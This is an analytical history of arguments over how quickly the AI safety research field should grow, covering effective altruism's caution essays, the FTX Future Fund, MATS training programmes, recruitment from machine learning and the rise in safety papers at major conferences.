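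Bioethics shows how much a small group can do when outside events help. In the 1960s, medical scandals and new techniques such as heart transplants raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from donors and other early funders between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did. When courts and government commissions wanted experts, the bioethicists had already worked on these questions, and their early influence on law and teaching lasted. Muehlhauser thought the funders had done the obvious things and were lucky that the result was so large.

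Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew very slowly. Since the 1960s, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine could revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Its founder, Eric Drexler, had advocated it since the mid-1980s, but the US government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded him and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

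Muehlhauser identified the same three problems in both fields:

1. Early advocates wrote for the public and courted the media before they had done much scientific or technical work. They got a lot of coverage. This annoyed scientists in the neighbouring fields, cryobiology and chemistry, who thought that an idea without scientific support was getting more attention than their own research. Some also believed, wrongly, that the coverage had brought in a lot of money.
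2. The advocates were critical and dismissive of those neighbouring fields, although they were the most natural source of recruits and research funding.
3. The established scientists responded by keeping the advocates out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block new members with links to cryonics, passed over existing ones for promotion, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser noted that this witness might be biased.

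AI safety in 2014 also had famous advocates, little technical work to show, and a large neighbouring science that it needed. But Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether these mistakes had much effect on cryonics or molecular nanotechnology. Both may have stayed small simply because scientists doubted that they would work. That would also explain the hostility, and why the advocates had so little technical progress to report before they went to the press.

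Two failures are not enough to show that early publicity stunts a field. One would also need to know how often fields that sought it flourished, and Muehlhauser did not choose his cases to answer that question. Some of his cases suggest the opposite. Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass audience through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, when neoliberalism was still a small intellectual movement. By 1980, neoliberal ideas had become dominant in Britain and the United States. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through large networks of small donors.

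The history of neoliberalism also offers some support for selectivity. Hayek urged patient work with academics and other intellectuals rather than the pursuit of short-term political aims. Supporters of the economic analysis of law took a similar approach, and by 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended training seminars run by one organiser, Henry Manne. Yet Muehlhauser suspected that neoliberalism owed its success mainly to business interests that benefited from its policies, and no comparable group stood to profit from AI safety.

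The case studies justify only the advice that a young field dependent on an established science should avoid insulting it and have some technical work to show before seeking publicity. Following this would do little harm even if Muehlhauser's explanation is wrong, and the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference had already done much of it. The advice gives the field no reason to stay small or turn away qualified researchers.

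### Faithful messages and decisions that are hard to undo

In the same year, the Centre for Effective Altruism published two essays in favour of caution, both about effective altruism as a whole. In the first, Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel argued that movements should be wary of decisions they cannot easily reverse. A small movement can try to become large at any time, but a large one probably cannot shrink without serious damage. While it is unclear which size is better, staying small keeps both options open.

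They defined a decision's reversibility as the inverse of the cost of undoing it. Reversibility matters most when people are moderately uncertain and expect to learn more. If they already know which option is better, or cannot find out, keeping the choice open is worth little. A large enough expected benefit can also outweigh the risk. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) they added that a movement with repeated chances to take such a decision will almost certainly take it eventually, unless the probability keeps falling towards zero. If the chance is at least 5% a year, for example, the probability of not taking it for 50 years is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. They concluded that movements tend to grow large by default, and should consider beforehand whether they want to.

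The argument is weaker for AI safety than for a movement that expects to last for generations. If a field delays recruiting, it cannot later give its members the years of experience they missed, so staying small can be as hard to reverse as growing. Schubert and Garfinkel acknowledged that keeping options open is worth less if a movement will be short-lived or its best opportunities will soon pass. Their warning should therefore count for less in AI safety if the field has little time.

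The second essay, Kerry Vaughan's *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), was about how complicated ideas change as they pass from person to person. Vaughan compared this to a children's game in which players whisper a message down a line until it comes out garbled. In this model, a means of communication is more faithful if it can cover many ideas, treat them in depth, reach people when they are ready to change their minds, and adapt to their responses. A long conversation does well on all four counts, unlike a political argument on Twitter, which fails them all.

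Vaughan's main example was earning to give, the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate more. Its supporters had defended it, with many qualifications, in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis. Newspapers reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." In Cotton-Barratt's model, such coverage could win recruits quickly but reduce the number who might ever join. The Centre therefore moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups.

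The essay was influential. According to *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a later response by a social media campaigner, effective altruists widely refer to the model. In *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision*, a student organiser proposed moving away from broad introductory events, partly because they might misrepresent the ideas and damage the group's reputation. Vaughan later supported a more relaxed approach for simple ideas, such as giving to effective charities, because some misunderstandings do less harm than others.

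AI safety was a harder case. Karnofsky's complaint about inaccurate media stories was essentially the same as Vaughan's, and he thought such stories could lead to bad regulation. But long conversations reach few people, so an argument that depends on them can't build public support for a law by itself. Faithful communication was much better suited to recruiting researchers than to winning over voters.

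In October 2018 Wiblin and Lempel (2018) brought many of these worries together for 80,000 Hours in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. The article has changed since, and now discusses the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The revised version names AI policy and strategy as perhaps the riskiest area 80,000 Hours recommends, because success is hard to measure, progress depends on groups with conflicting interests, and people dispute whether the problem is real. It lists several ways rapid growth can hurt such a field. New staff need training and management that may be in short supply, and undoing the growth means firing people. Visible but mediocre research may also put off the best graduate students, who judge a subject by the typical paper they see.

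80,000 Hours cites its own history as an example. It promoted earning to give early on because the idea brought easy publicity, and years later many people still thought this was the organisation's main recommendation. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that slow growth also has large costs, but it leans towards caution because it thinks the benefits of growth are easier to see than the harms, which makes people more likely to overrate growth than to underrate it.

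### Divided opinion in 2020

By 2020 some effective altruists thought caution had gone too far. That February, 80,000 Hours published interview excerpts in *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020). It had asked people whose work it respected whether effective altruism should grow faster or slower, and whether it should be broader or narrower. The questions were not about AI safety, though AI came up in the answers.

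One contributor wanted the movement to reach "100% of everybody" and thought a few thousand talented people would not be enough. Almost none of the philanthropists this person met outside the movement had heard of it. The contributor also thought it was a mistake that the movement's main conference was smaller than it had been four years earlier.

Another contributor wanted the movement to stay "pretty narrow", because large movements are hard to manage and this one was still working out what it was. The contributor thought it should look for people in roughly the top 10% for altruism and the top 1% for performance in their fields. If the two qualities were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would qualify. But the contributor also thought the movement was growing a little too slowly, and favoured steady exponential growth. At that rate of eligibility, a country of 60 million would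 have 60,000 suitable people, far more than the movement had recruited anywhere.

Others questioned how the movement treated and chose its recruits. One contributor wanted it to improve its culture before worrying about its size, saying that people could come away feeling that they were "basically worth nothing" unless they worked for one of a handful of organisations focused on powerful AI arriving soon. Jobs in the movement were already hard to get, and the contributor feared that growth without more jobs would make the disappointment worse. Another thought that "young, nerdy, philosopher types" were bad at persuading people unlike themselves, and suggested that members with scarce skills recruit others in their own professions. This would widen the range of recruits without appealing to the general public.

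One contributor thought the movement's ideal size depended on when transformative AI would arrive. If it was close, building a mass movement would compete with more urgent work. It would also be somewhat dishonest, because the public message would probably leave out that many of the leaders expected the world to change beyond recognition within ten years. If AI was far off, the movement should try to attract a mass following, since movements that fail to pass on their ideas and skills to younger people tend to die out. Uncertainty had left effective altruists ambivalent, which the contributor thought was bad in some ways but possibly better than committing to either course.

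The interviews don't show how common each view was. 80,000 Hours chose contributors whose work it admired, and most answered without preparation. But even people who approved of the shift towards caution had begun to wonder whether it had gone too far. The contributor who was torn over AI timelines was "really happy" that the movement had switched from expanding as quickly as possible to expanding carefully, but now suspected that it should move slightly back the other way.

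## The case for rapid expansion in the 2021 to 2022 funding boom, and the objections to it

In February 2020, people who wanted effective altruism to grow faster acknowledged that jobs in the movement were scarce. Two years later, a large new donor, the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was advertising for projects. FTX had set up the foundation in February 2021, and the EA Forum's page on it dates the launch of its Future Fund to late February 2022.

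The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. Even the lower figure was more than ten times what donors had given AI safety in 2017. But the fund was also interested in pandemics, institutions, economic growth and effective altruism, so AI safety could expect only part of the money.

The fund particularly wanted "massively scalable" projects, ones that could eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. It asked applicants how much money their project could use each year at its largest. It was also willing to pay professionals, academics and students to leave their current work. The fund's team of four received about 1,700 applications in the first round, which closed on 21 March. To spread the work, the fund gave 21 part-time grantmakers their own budgets. According to *Announcing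 the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), these typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months.

The Future Fund called these methods tests. It planned to expand the ones that worked and to try something entirely different if bold experiments failed. Schubert and Garfinkel had advised movements to stay small while the right size was unclear, whereas the Future Fund hoped to find the right size by spending. That is faster, but a funder can end a grant programme much more easily than it can reverse the career changes the programme has paid for.

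Open Philanthropy was expanding too, and had a team working to grow the community of effective altruists who worked on the long-term future. AI was also improving quickly. Three years after OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, newer models could write code and explain jokes. The field was already producing much more research. *Understanding AI alignment research*, published in June 2022, examined preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. It reports that the number of articles rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 by 2022. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, so some of the increase may come from people publishing ideas they would previously have discussed only in private.

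### Too few people and plenty of money

Supporters of expansion pointed first to how small the field was. McAleese and Hilton both estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety full-time. By comparison, more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019. In *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, Slattery (2023) gave a typical version of the argument, that only a small portion of the people who could contribute to AI safety were working on it, and that those already in the field lacked support, resources and guidance.

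The comparison shows that the field was small, but more people would help only if they had useful work to do and someone to teach them. Teachers were scarce. One supporter of wider outreach recalled a training camp with about 30 places for 500 applicants, and another with 40 places for 200. These figures could support either side, since they suggest both that many willing people had nowhere to learn and that the field was already attracting more people than it could teach.

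New money strengthened the argument for growth. When money is scarce, a grant to an unproven researcher takes funds from a proven one, but a funder whose money would otherwise sit unspent can accept many more failures. Unproven researchers still take up the time of mentors and grantmakers, which donors cannot quickly buy more of. *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022) describes this problem. The hub wanted to arrange individual conversations with leading researchers in many fields. It had money to hire and offered a $200 bounty for nominating someone, but its bottleneck was finding people who were good at such conversations.

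Supporters concluded that the field needed people who could multiply the work of others, such as teachers, recruiters and founders. Ryan Kidd of MATS later said that without a workshop in December 2021 and January 2022, he would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow.

### Recruiting from machine learning

Training newcomers is slow, and many thousands of people already knew how to build AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley, argued in an opinion published in the Alignment Newsletter that safety could not succeed without them. He thought research agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence would attract too few people in time, and that researchers who took no interest in the risks of existing systems would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar risks. He also argued that a larger community could make safety methods cheaper,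 which would make companies more likely to use them.

Hendrycks also thought that giving AI systems desirable properties would take a rapid accumulation of small improvements, which a few specialists in existential risk could not produce. On this view, the field needed a great many competent people, rather than the few exceptional ones MIRI and Bostrom had thought it depended on. He planned to attract them with interesting problems instead of philosophical arguments, and to "make work towards safer systems rewarded with prestige".

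In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out an approach they called pragmatic AI safety. They thought much existing safety research could not absorb many people because it was mathematical and speculative, and it was unclear which problems to work on. In their view, machine learning researchers had better habits for large-scale work because they broke distant goals into small experimental problems, measured their results objectively and competed to improve on them. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to do the same with problems such as making models honest, detecting unusual inputs and making models resist deliberate attacks.

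"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had made a similar appeal to machine learning researchers in 2016. Hendrycks and Woodside added a condition for growth, asking researchers to show by measurement that their work improved safety without also improving general abilities. Safety research often makes AI more capable as well, because a model that understands the world better may make fewer harmful mistakes and be more useful for everything else. A few careful people might manage this danger by judgement, but a community of thousands could not rely on that. Hendrycks and Woodside didn't expect their approach to replace the others.

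### Changing sides

A more ambitious proposal from this period was to persuade capabilities researchers, one conversation at a time, to move into safety until most AI research was about safety. Each move would add a researcher to safety and take one away from capabilities. The plan's backers also wanted to give safety work more prestige than capabilities research, much as green energy has more prestige than fossil fuels.

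A critic replied that people in AI safety would need hundreds of thousands of hours or more to talk to everyone in AI. Several prominent researchers had already discussed the risks at length and remained unconvinced. The critic also doubted that converts would slow AI down much. If 400 people worked on safety and 40,000 on capabilities, moving 100 people from capabilities to safety would increase the safety workforce by 25% and reduce the capabilities workforce by 0.25%. If progress in each depended on the logarithm of the number of people, safety would gain about 90 times as much as capabilities would lose, so an equally able recruit from physics would be worth almost as much as one from an AI company.

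A supporter of the plan answered that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress towards general AI. If 1,000 people do the capabilities work that matters, moving 100 of them out reduces that workforce by 10%, and the gain to safety is only about twice the loss to capabilities. The benefit of slowing AI this way depends on how concentrated progress is and whether companies can replace the people they lose. Neither side offered much evidence on these questions. Both agreed that the field needed better courses and more careful outreach to senior researchers.

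### Hiring the most famous minds

Money also encouraged people who still believed that a few exceptional researchers would matter most, because they could now imagine hiring the best mathematicians in the world. In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. posted two draft emails and gave readers until 23 June to object. In one, P. asked Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician often described as the best alive, to consider alignment. In the other, P. urged Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to assemble his dream team for the problem immediately instead of waiting until powerful AI was close.

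Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had already said "we'd absolutely pay him" if Tao showed an interest. But his advisers always told him that people at that level won't work for money on problems that bore them, and he said that experience with university professors supported this. A reader of P.'s post doubted that this was true so generally. The reader noted that Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, had left an associate professorship at MIT for a hedge fund, and that the Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields Medal winners. The reader did not know whether money was the reason in any of these cases.

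Other readers objected to the emails themselves. One found the draft to Tao pushy because it told a stranger what was important without giving him a technical reason to agree. Another argued that each clumsy approach leaves a famous person less patient, so a later, better approach is less likely to succeed. Dalton and Vollmer had made a similar point about whoever speaks first on a subject. P. dropped the plan to write to Tao after learning that someone with a better chance would contact Tao soon.

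The discussion included one success, though P. had nothing to do with it. Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, had said on his blog that he might spend a year on alignment for $500,000. Before the discussion ended, he announced that he would work on it for a year at OpenAI. He already knew the arguments and many of the people, so his case is weak evidence of whether money could win over someone indifferent. Some people in the field would also have considered it a poor result because OpenAI builds advanced AI.

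*Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* proposed paying Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and similar people as much as top athletes, actors and musicians to join an exclusive fellowship, chosen from a list drawn up by leading alignment researchers. The proposer thought the idea was at least worth testing because so little time was left. Critics questioned whether the field was short of mathematical talent, since alignment also required people who could decide what the problem was. The hires would be expensive but few, so this kind of expansion avoided most of the problems of training and managing large numbers of people.

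### Committed newcomers and skilled researchers

Plans to train students carried different risks from plans to win over established researchers. A commenter on a 2020 review of the AI safety literature had already distinguished between helping people who care about the mission, usually undergraduates in effective altruism, to gain the skills and persuading skilled AI researchers to join.

Committed newcomers need time to become good, and may produce a lot of weak work in the meantime. The commenter was not very worried about this, because people who care about the goal will usually listen when reminded of it. These people were also already trying to enter the field. Ignoring them would probably leave them under ordinary academic pressure to publish, and telling them to stop could harm the field's culture.

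The commenter saw little problem with skilled researchers who come to care about the mission, but worried about those who join because AI safety has become interesting or fashionable. If enough of them arrived, they could take over the field and turn it to other questions. AI safety needed respectability, but respectability would attract these people. The commenter's best answer was to bring as many committed people as possible into the field early, so that they could shape what later arrivals found. This argument supports rapid growth by the first route as protection against the second.

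Another participant in the exchange was happy to help anyone who wanted to contribute, whatever their skill, but distrusted using incentives to grow the field, because prestige could attract people with no interest in preventing harm and tempt committed researchers away from the problem. Hendrycks was counting on prestige. He could accept recruits with mixed motives because he wanted well-defined problems with measurable results, for which motives matter less. Someone who thinks the important problems are still undefined has more reason to care why people join.

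*Diary of a Doomer*, a later memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, gives the commenter's worry some support. Its writer recalls that most AI researchers who took up alignment before 2022 did not seriously engage with the danger of human extinction, and that treating safety as a machine learning problem made it harder to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. This is one person's recollection, and many of the newcomers did make progress on practical problems with language models.

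In a July 2022 memo, later published as *EA and longtermism* (2023), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for growing the long-term community proposed recruiting people by appealing directly to existential risk. Recruiters had usually introduced effective altruism first, then the importance of the distant future, and only then the dangers of AI. The officer feared that this put off people who found the philosophy abstract or disliked the do-gooding image, but who would have responded to the simpler message that they and their families might die. The officer also thought it more honest to tell people at the start where recruiters hoped they would end up.

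The officer wanted a moderate shift of effort for a few years and expected the older route to keep attracting good people. The officer thought the strongest objection was that relatively few people working full-time on AI or pandemic risk had joined because of existential risk alone, though this seemed less true by 2023. But few groups had tried appealing directly to existential risk, so the small number of such recruits did not show that this approach would fail.

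### The memo against mass movement building

The best-known objection to rapid expansion survives mainly in a later description. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post in favour of much faster growth, Kidd recalled an "influential memo from 2022" against mass movement building in AI safety. He described the objection as being that mass recruitment would dilute the quality of the field, but gave no more of its reasoning. He also complained that grantmakers had slowed the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, but offered no evidence that the memo was the reason.

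Others feared that recruiting for safety would end up strengthening capabilities research, because recruits could easily change sides. An August 2022 essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) imagined a friendly "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. According to the essay, AI safety already worked like this because the people making AI more powerful and the people trying to make it safe were closely connected.

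A commenter on Kidd's 2025 post, who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, described one such case. The participant the commenter most clearly influenced had at first seemed uninterested in AI safety, then decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI, where they still worked several years later. The commenter nevertheless guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm overall. One case shows that recruiting can backfire, but not how often it does. Bergal's multiplier argument also applies to harm, since a recruiter who can start someone on a career of useful work in an afternoon could start them on a harmful one just as quickly. The recruiter learns little about the person in that time and has almost no influence over what they do afterwards.

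Hendrycks and Woodside's safeguard of measuring capabilities can help keep a safety paper from speeding up AI, but it cannot stop people from taking their new skills to a different job.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its foundation shut down, ending the Future Fund after about nine months. The fund had already stopped taking open applications in March, but it had planned to repeat and expand the methods that worked. The collapse ended that plan and the prospect of as much as $1 billion a year in funding.

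The field kept growing with other funders' money. On 2 December the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative announced its launch on the EA Forum and advertised for staff. MATS ran a programme that winter and added staff to give its researchers individual help. McAleese's 2025 lists include many organisations founded after 2022. Growth might have been faster if the fund had survived, and it is unclear from these examples how many planned projects lost their funding. ChatGPT came out in the month the fund collapsed, so the public's sudden interest in AI may have contributed as much to any later change in the field as the loss of a donor did.

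FTX's failure most weakened the argument that money was no longer the limit, which had always depended on the wealth of a few donors, much of it tied to cryptocurrency. The shortage of people remained, and so did Hendrycks's case for recruiting in machine learning. But with less money available, a grant to an unproven newcomer was again more likely to leave less for someone else.

The collapse also made effective altruism a less attractive name to recruit under. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a later essay on the movement's turn towards programmes specifically about AI, suggested that the turn might partly reflect a wish to cut ties with the past after FTX. Faster AI progress was another reason, and perhaps a more creditable one. FTX cannot have been the original cause, because the Open Philanthropy officer had proposed such a change four months before the collapse. When the memo appeared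 in 2023, the officer thought that effective altruism had lost most, and maybe all, of its public relations advantage over existential risk as a label. FTX's disgrace and the growing respectability of worries about AI would both have reduced that advantage.

By March 2023 some people doubted that recruiting for AI safety did any good. Slattery, who was considering this work as a career, asked readers to check the case for it and offered up to ten of them as much as $200 each for useful answers. Yonatan Cale, the first to reply, cited a post about the closing of the Lightcone offices, a workspace for people in the field, as an example of the view that community building around AI safety was doing net harm. Cale wasn't sure this view was right, but thought it described a real danger, especially for recruiters who judged themselves by how many people they brought in.

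In response, Slattery proposed surveying experts on what the field needed and having them supervise recruiting projects. Cale thought this could go badly wrong because some of the experts might be making the situation worse. Using a number he made up for the example, he said he would not be surprised if 85% of self-described safety researchers approved of work that advanced capabilities. A poll could not settle a disagreement about who counted as an expert. Slattery saw these concerns as reasons to recruit more carefully, and Cale agreed that they did not justify ending all community building.

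### Kidd's reply in May 2023

MATS was an obvious target for such criticism because it trained many of the field's new researchers. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) called the objections real and important, and replied to three of them.

The first objection was that programmes were training more people than the field could employ or fund. This was nearly the reverse of the worry in early 2022, when donors were looking for people to fund. Kidd pointed to three former participants who had started teams or organisations that could hire others: a group at MIRI, the company Leap Labs, and Apollo Research. He also expected new employers and funders to arrive as interest in AI grew. Participants who returned to universities or companies would still count as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills for a later job in alignment.

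The three new groups were good evidence that training could create jobs as well as fill them. The rest of Kidd's reply relied on a forecast and a generous definition of success. He did not say how many former participants had found work in the field, which would have answered the objection more directly. His forecast about employers proved correct, but many of the new jobs were in government bodies, which may have wanted to hire different kinds of people.

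The second objection was that MATS would increase the supply of capabilities researchers and add to the excitement about AI. Kidd thought most participants would have worked in AI anyway. He had some evidence for this, since the typical participant was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only about 10% were undergraduates. He also concluded that participants generally came from AI safety and effective altruism circles, based on 381 people's answers about how they heard of the summer 2023 programme. MATS paid much less than a technology company internship and required applicants to know the basics of AI safety and answer difficult questions about it, which probably discouraged people who only wanted a well-paid career in AI. However, Kidd could not observe what participants would have done without MATS.

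He also thought that one more median MATS participant working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation, while safety still had many easy problems to solve. Even if a group of participants produced between one and five capabilities researchers, which he considered very unlikely, he expected the others to do far more good than those few did harm.

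This estimate was entirely a matter of judgement, and the argument depended heavily on it. Taken literally, it means that a programme would do more good than harm even if four in five of its participants went into capabilities research. The estimate also concerns median researchers, while much of the danger may come from a few exceptional people who speed up AI far more than the typical researcher. A programme that selects for unusual technical ability might produce such a person.

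By 2025 Kidd had better figures. He estimated that 80% of former MATS participants worked on AI safety and about 2% worked on capabilities at the leading AI companies. On those numbers, each person working on capabilities would have to do 40 times as much harm as each person working on safety did good for the two to cancel out. But the 80% includes people working on safety at for-profit companies, who made up 22% of all former participants, and some critics think that such work helps the companies more than it helps safety. Someone who counted it as harmful would compare 24% of participants with 58%, and the harm per person would then only have to be about two and a half times as great as the good.

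The third objection was that newcomers would defer to their mentors and weaken independent thinking in the field. Kidd described what MATS did to prevent this. One month into the main part of the programme, participants had to submit a plan covering the danger they wanted to reduce, how their project would help and what they would produce. MATS mixed people from different research groups in its housing and discussion courses, invited speakers who disagreed with one another, and told participants to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors thought. Participants also spent much more time with one another than with their mentors.

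Several participants had changed mentors when their research interests diverged, which is modest evidence that they felt free to disagree. The rest of the reply was about the programme's methods, and Kidd had no measure of whether participants came to think more independently. Newcomers who talk mostly to one another can also adopt the same mistaken assumptions without deferring to anyone senior.

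MATS mainly followed the first of the two routes, training people who already cared about AI risk. About a tenth of participants were postdoctoral researchers, and Kidd wanted more of them. He had largely left recruiting senior scientists to other groups, but no longer believed they were doing it adequately. For the summer 2023 programme, MATS also advertised more widely, including on Twitter and through a popular video maker's YouTube and TikTok channels. Kidd expected this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, though few people had yet come from those sources. He thought longer timelines would favour slower growth and more careful work, but he believed timelines were short.

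## The case for opening the field to mainstream researchers and the public after 2023

In May 2023 Kidd still described the field's growth as something that funders and programmes like MATS largely controlled. But that year many people who had never dealt with either began working on AI safety or campaigning about it.

In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as it takes pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI,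 Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November the British and American governments both announced institutes to test advanced AI.

The British institute hired technical experts from leading AI companies and inspired similar bodies in other countries, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Funding for governance work also grew, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a timeline of the field.

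Much of the earlier case for caution, including Karnofsky's, had been about first impressions. After 2023 the public had already heard about the danger, and some of the best-known AI researchers had said it was real. Newcomers would keep arriving whether or not people in the field chose to teach, fund and work with them.

The attention also brought opposition. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes deeply felt criticism of the pause letter from people working on AI policy. It attributes the developing conflict between those most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about what powerful systems might do later partly to group identity. This looked like the controversy Cotton-Barratt had predicted, in which opinion limits a movement's final size. Anyone who wanted the field to grow after 2023 therefore had to consider its relations with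 others who worried about AI.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post, compares about 300 full-time technical safety researchers with at least 100,000 machine learning and AI researchers. Even at OpenAI, about seven of 400 people worked on the team studying how to align more advanced systems. If 1% of those 100,000 researchers had moved into safety, the number of technical safety researchers would have more than quadrupled.

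Many researchers took up the subject over the next three years. One project used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, based on its title and abstract. Of 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were classified as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
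| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, even though the project finished before NeurIPS 2026 and so could not count its papers. The conferences were also growing, so safety's share of all papers rose less, about 25-fold. Both multiples start from only nine papers in 2019, and nine more that year would have halved them. The growth since 2023 is less sensitive to a few extra papers at the start: in three years, the number of safety papers grew about tenfold and their share more than fivefold. The share had its largest proportional increase in 2024, when most accepted papers had been written after ChatGPT came out.

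Most of this growth came from outside the established field. The project also searched the papers' full text for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve had one, or 16%. Over the same period, the number of papers without a link rose from four to about 800. The project estimated that it missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to change this conclusion. MATS led the most papers of any organisation on the list, with 48 over the whole period, or about 2% of the total.

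The people who ran the project concluded from this that field-builders should now focus on making existing researchers' work better, more relevant and more varied, and worry less about the number of papers and researchers.

How convincing this is depends on what the classifier counted as safety. It sorted papers into four classes: the safety of advanced AI, including misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified papers by subject, without considering why they were written. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (657), alignment training (457), resistance to deliberately misleading inputs (adversarial robustness, 298), or attacking models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming, 286). A company that only wants a dependable chatbot has reasons to fund all of this work.

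Some safety topics have also become ordinary engineering. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that 25 preprints dealt with it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the increase to its becoming standard practice. A classifier that sorts papers by subject may count these as growth in safety research, although many of the people who wrote them don't see themselves as part of the field. Someone who thinks the main danger is AI that deceives its makers would find only 34 papers on scheming and deception. Only nine were about control, which tries to keep a system from doing damage even if it tries to. Researchers often publish this work as preprints or blog posts, which the project did not cover.

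A second classifier found far more papers but much slower growth. ETO's *AI safety* page, from a research observatory at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. That was 21% of the world total, which implies around 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference project found 585 safety papers in the same years, and a smaller total is expected because it covered only three conferences. American output rose by 66% and Chinese output by 365% in ETO's data, while the conference count rose about 40-fold. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that no authoritative definition of AI safety research existed. Its staff wrote their own, labelled articles by hand until they could apply it consistently, and trained a classifier on the results. Both projects show growth, but neither shows how many of the new authors would call themselves AI safety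 researchers.

### What insiders thought had gone wrong

While mainstream researchers were taking up safety, some people in the field were concluding that it had been too insular. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a report for the nonprofit research organisation FAR AI, covers interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was whether the field had made any big mistakes.

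Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments. The second most common answer, given by eight, was that it was too insular. More may have agreed, because McLean counted only people who raised a subject and did not ask everyone about every subject. The sample favoured senior people with varied opinions. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed.

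The eight had different kinds of insularity in mind. Two thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who work on AI ethics, even though both groups wanted independent audits and tests before companies released their systems. (In a later analysis, about 83% of co-authorship links were within one group or the other, which suggests that the gap remained wide.) Two wanted more contact with universities. Another two thought researchers from computer science or mathematics undervalued other disciplines. The last two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because it put newcomers off.

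The complaint about universities bore most directly on growth, because the field was missing out on talented people in mainstream AI. The field could address the other complaints through better manners, wider reading or new allies, without adding researchers.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people complaining that too many newcomers were stupid or irrational and that the field was less fun than it used to be. Three interviewees thought the field had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and government. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems.

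But many of those interviewed were wary of existing public campaigns. Four thought some people in the field pushed views that were too extreme or strange, and their examples included PauseAI's protests. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. David Krueger, an AI professor, by contrast, thought people in the field were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over.

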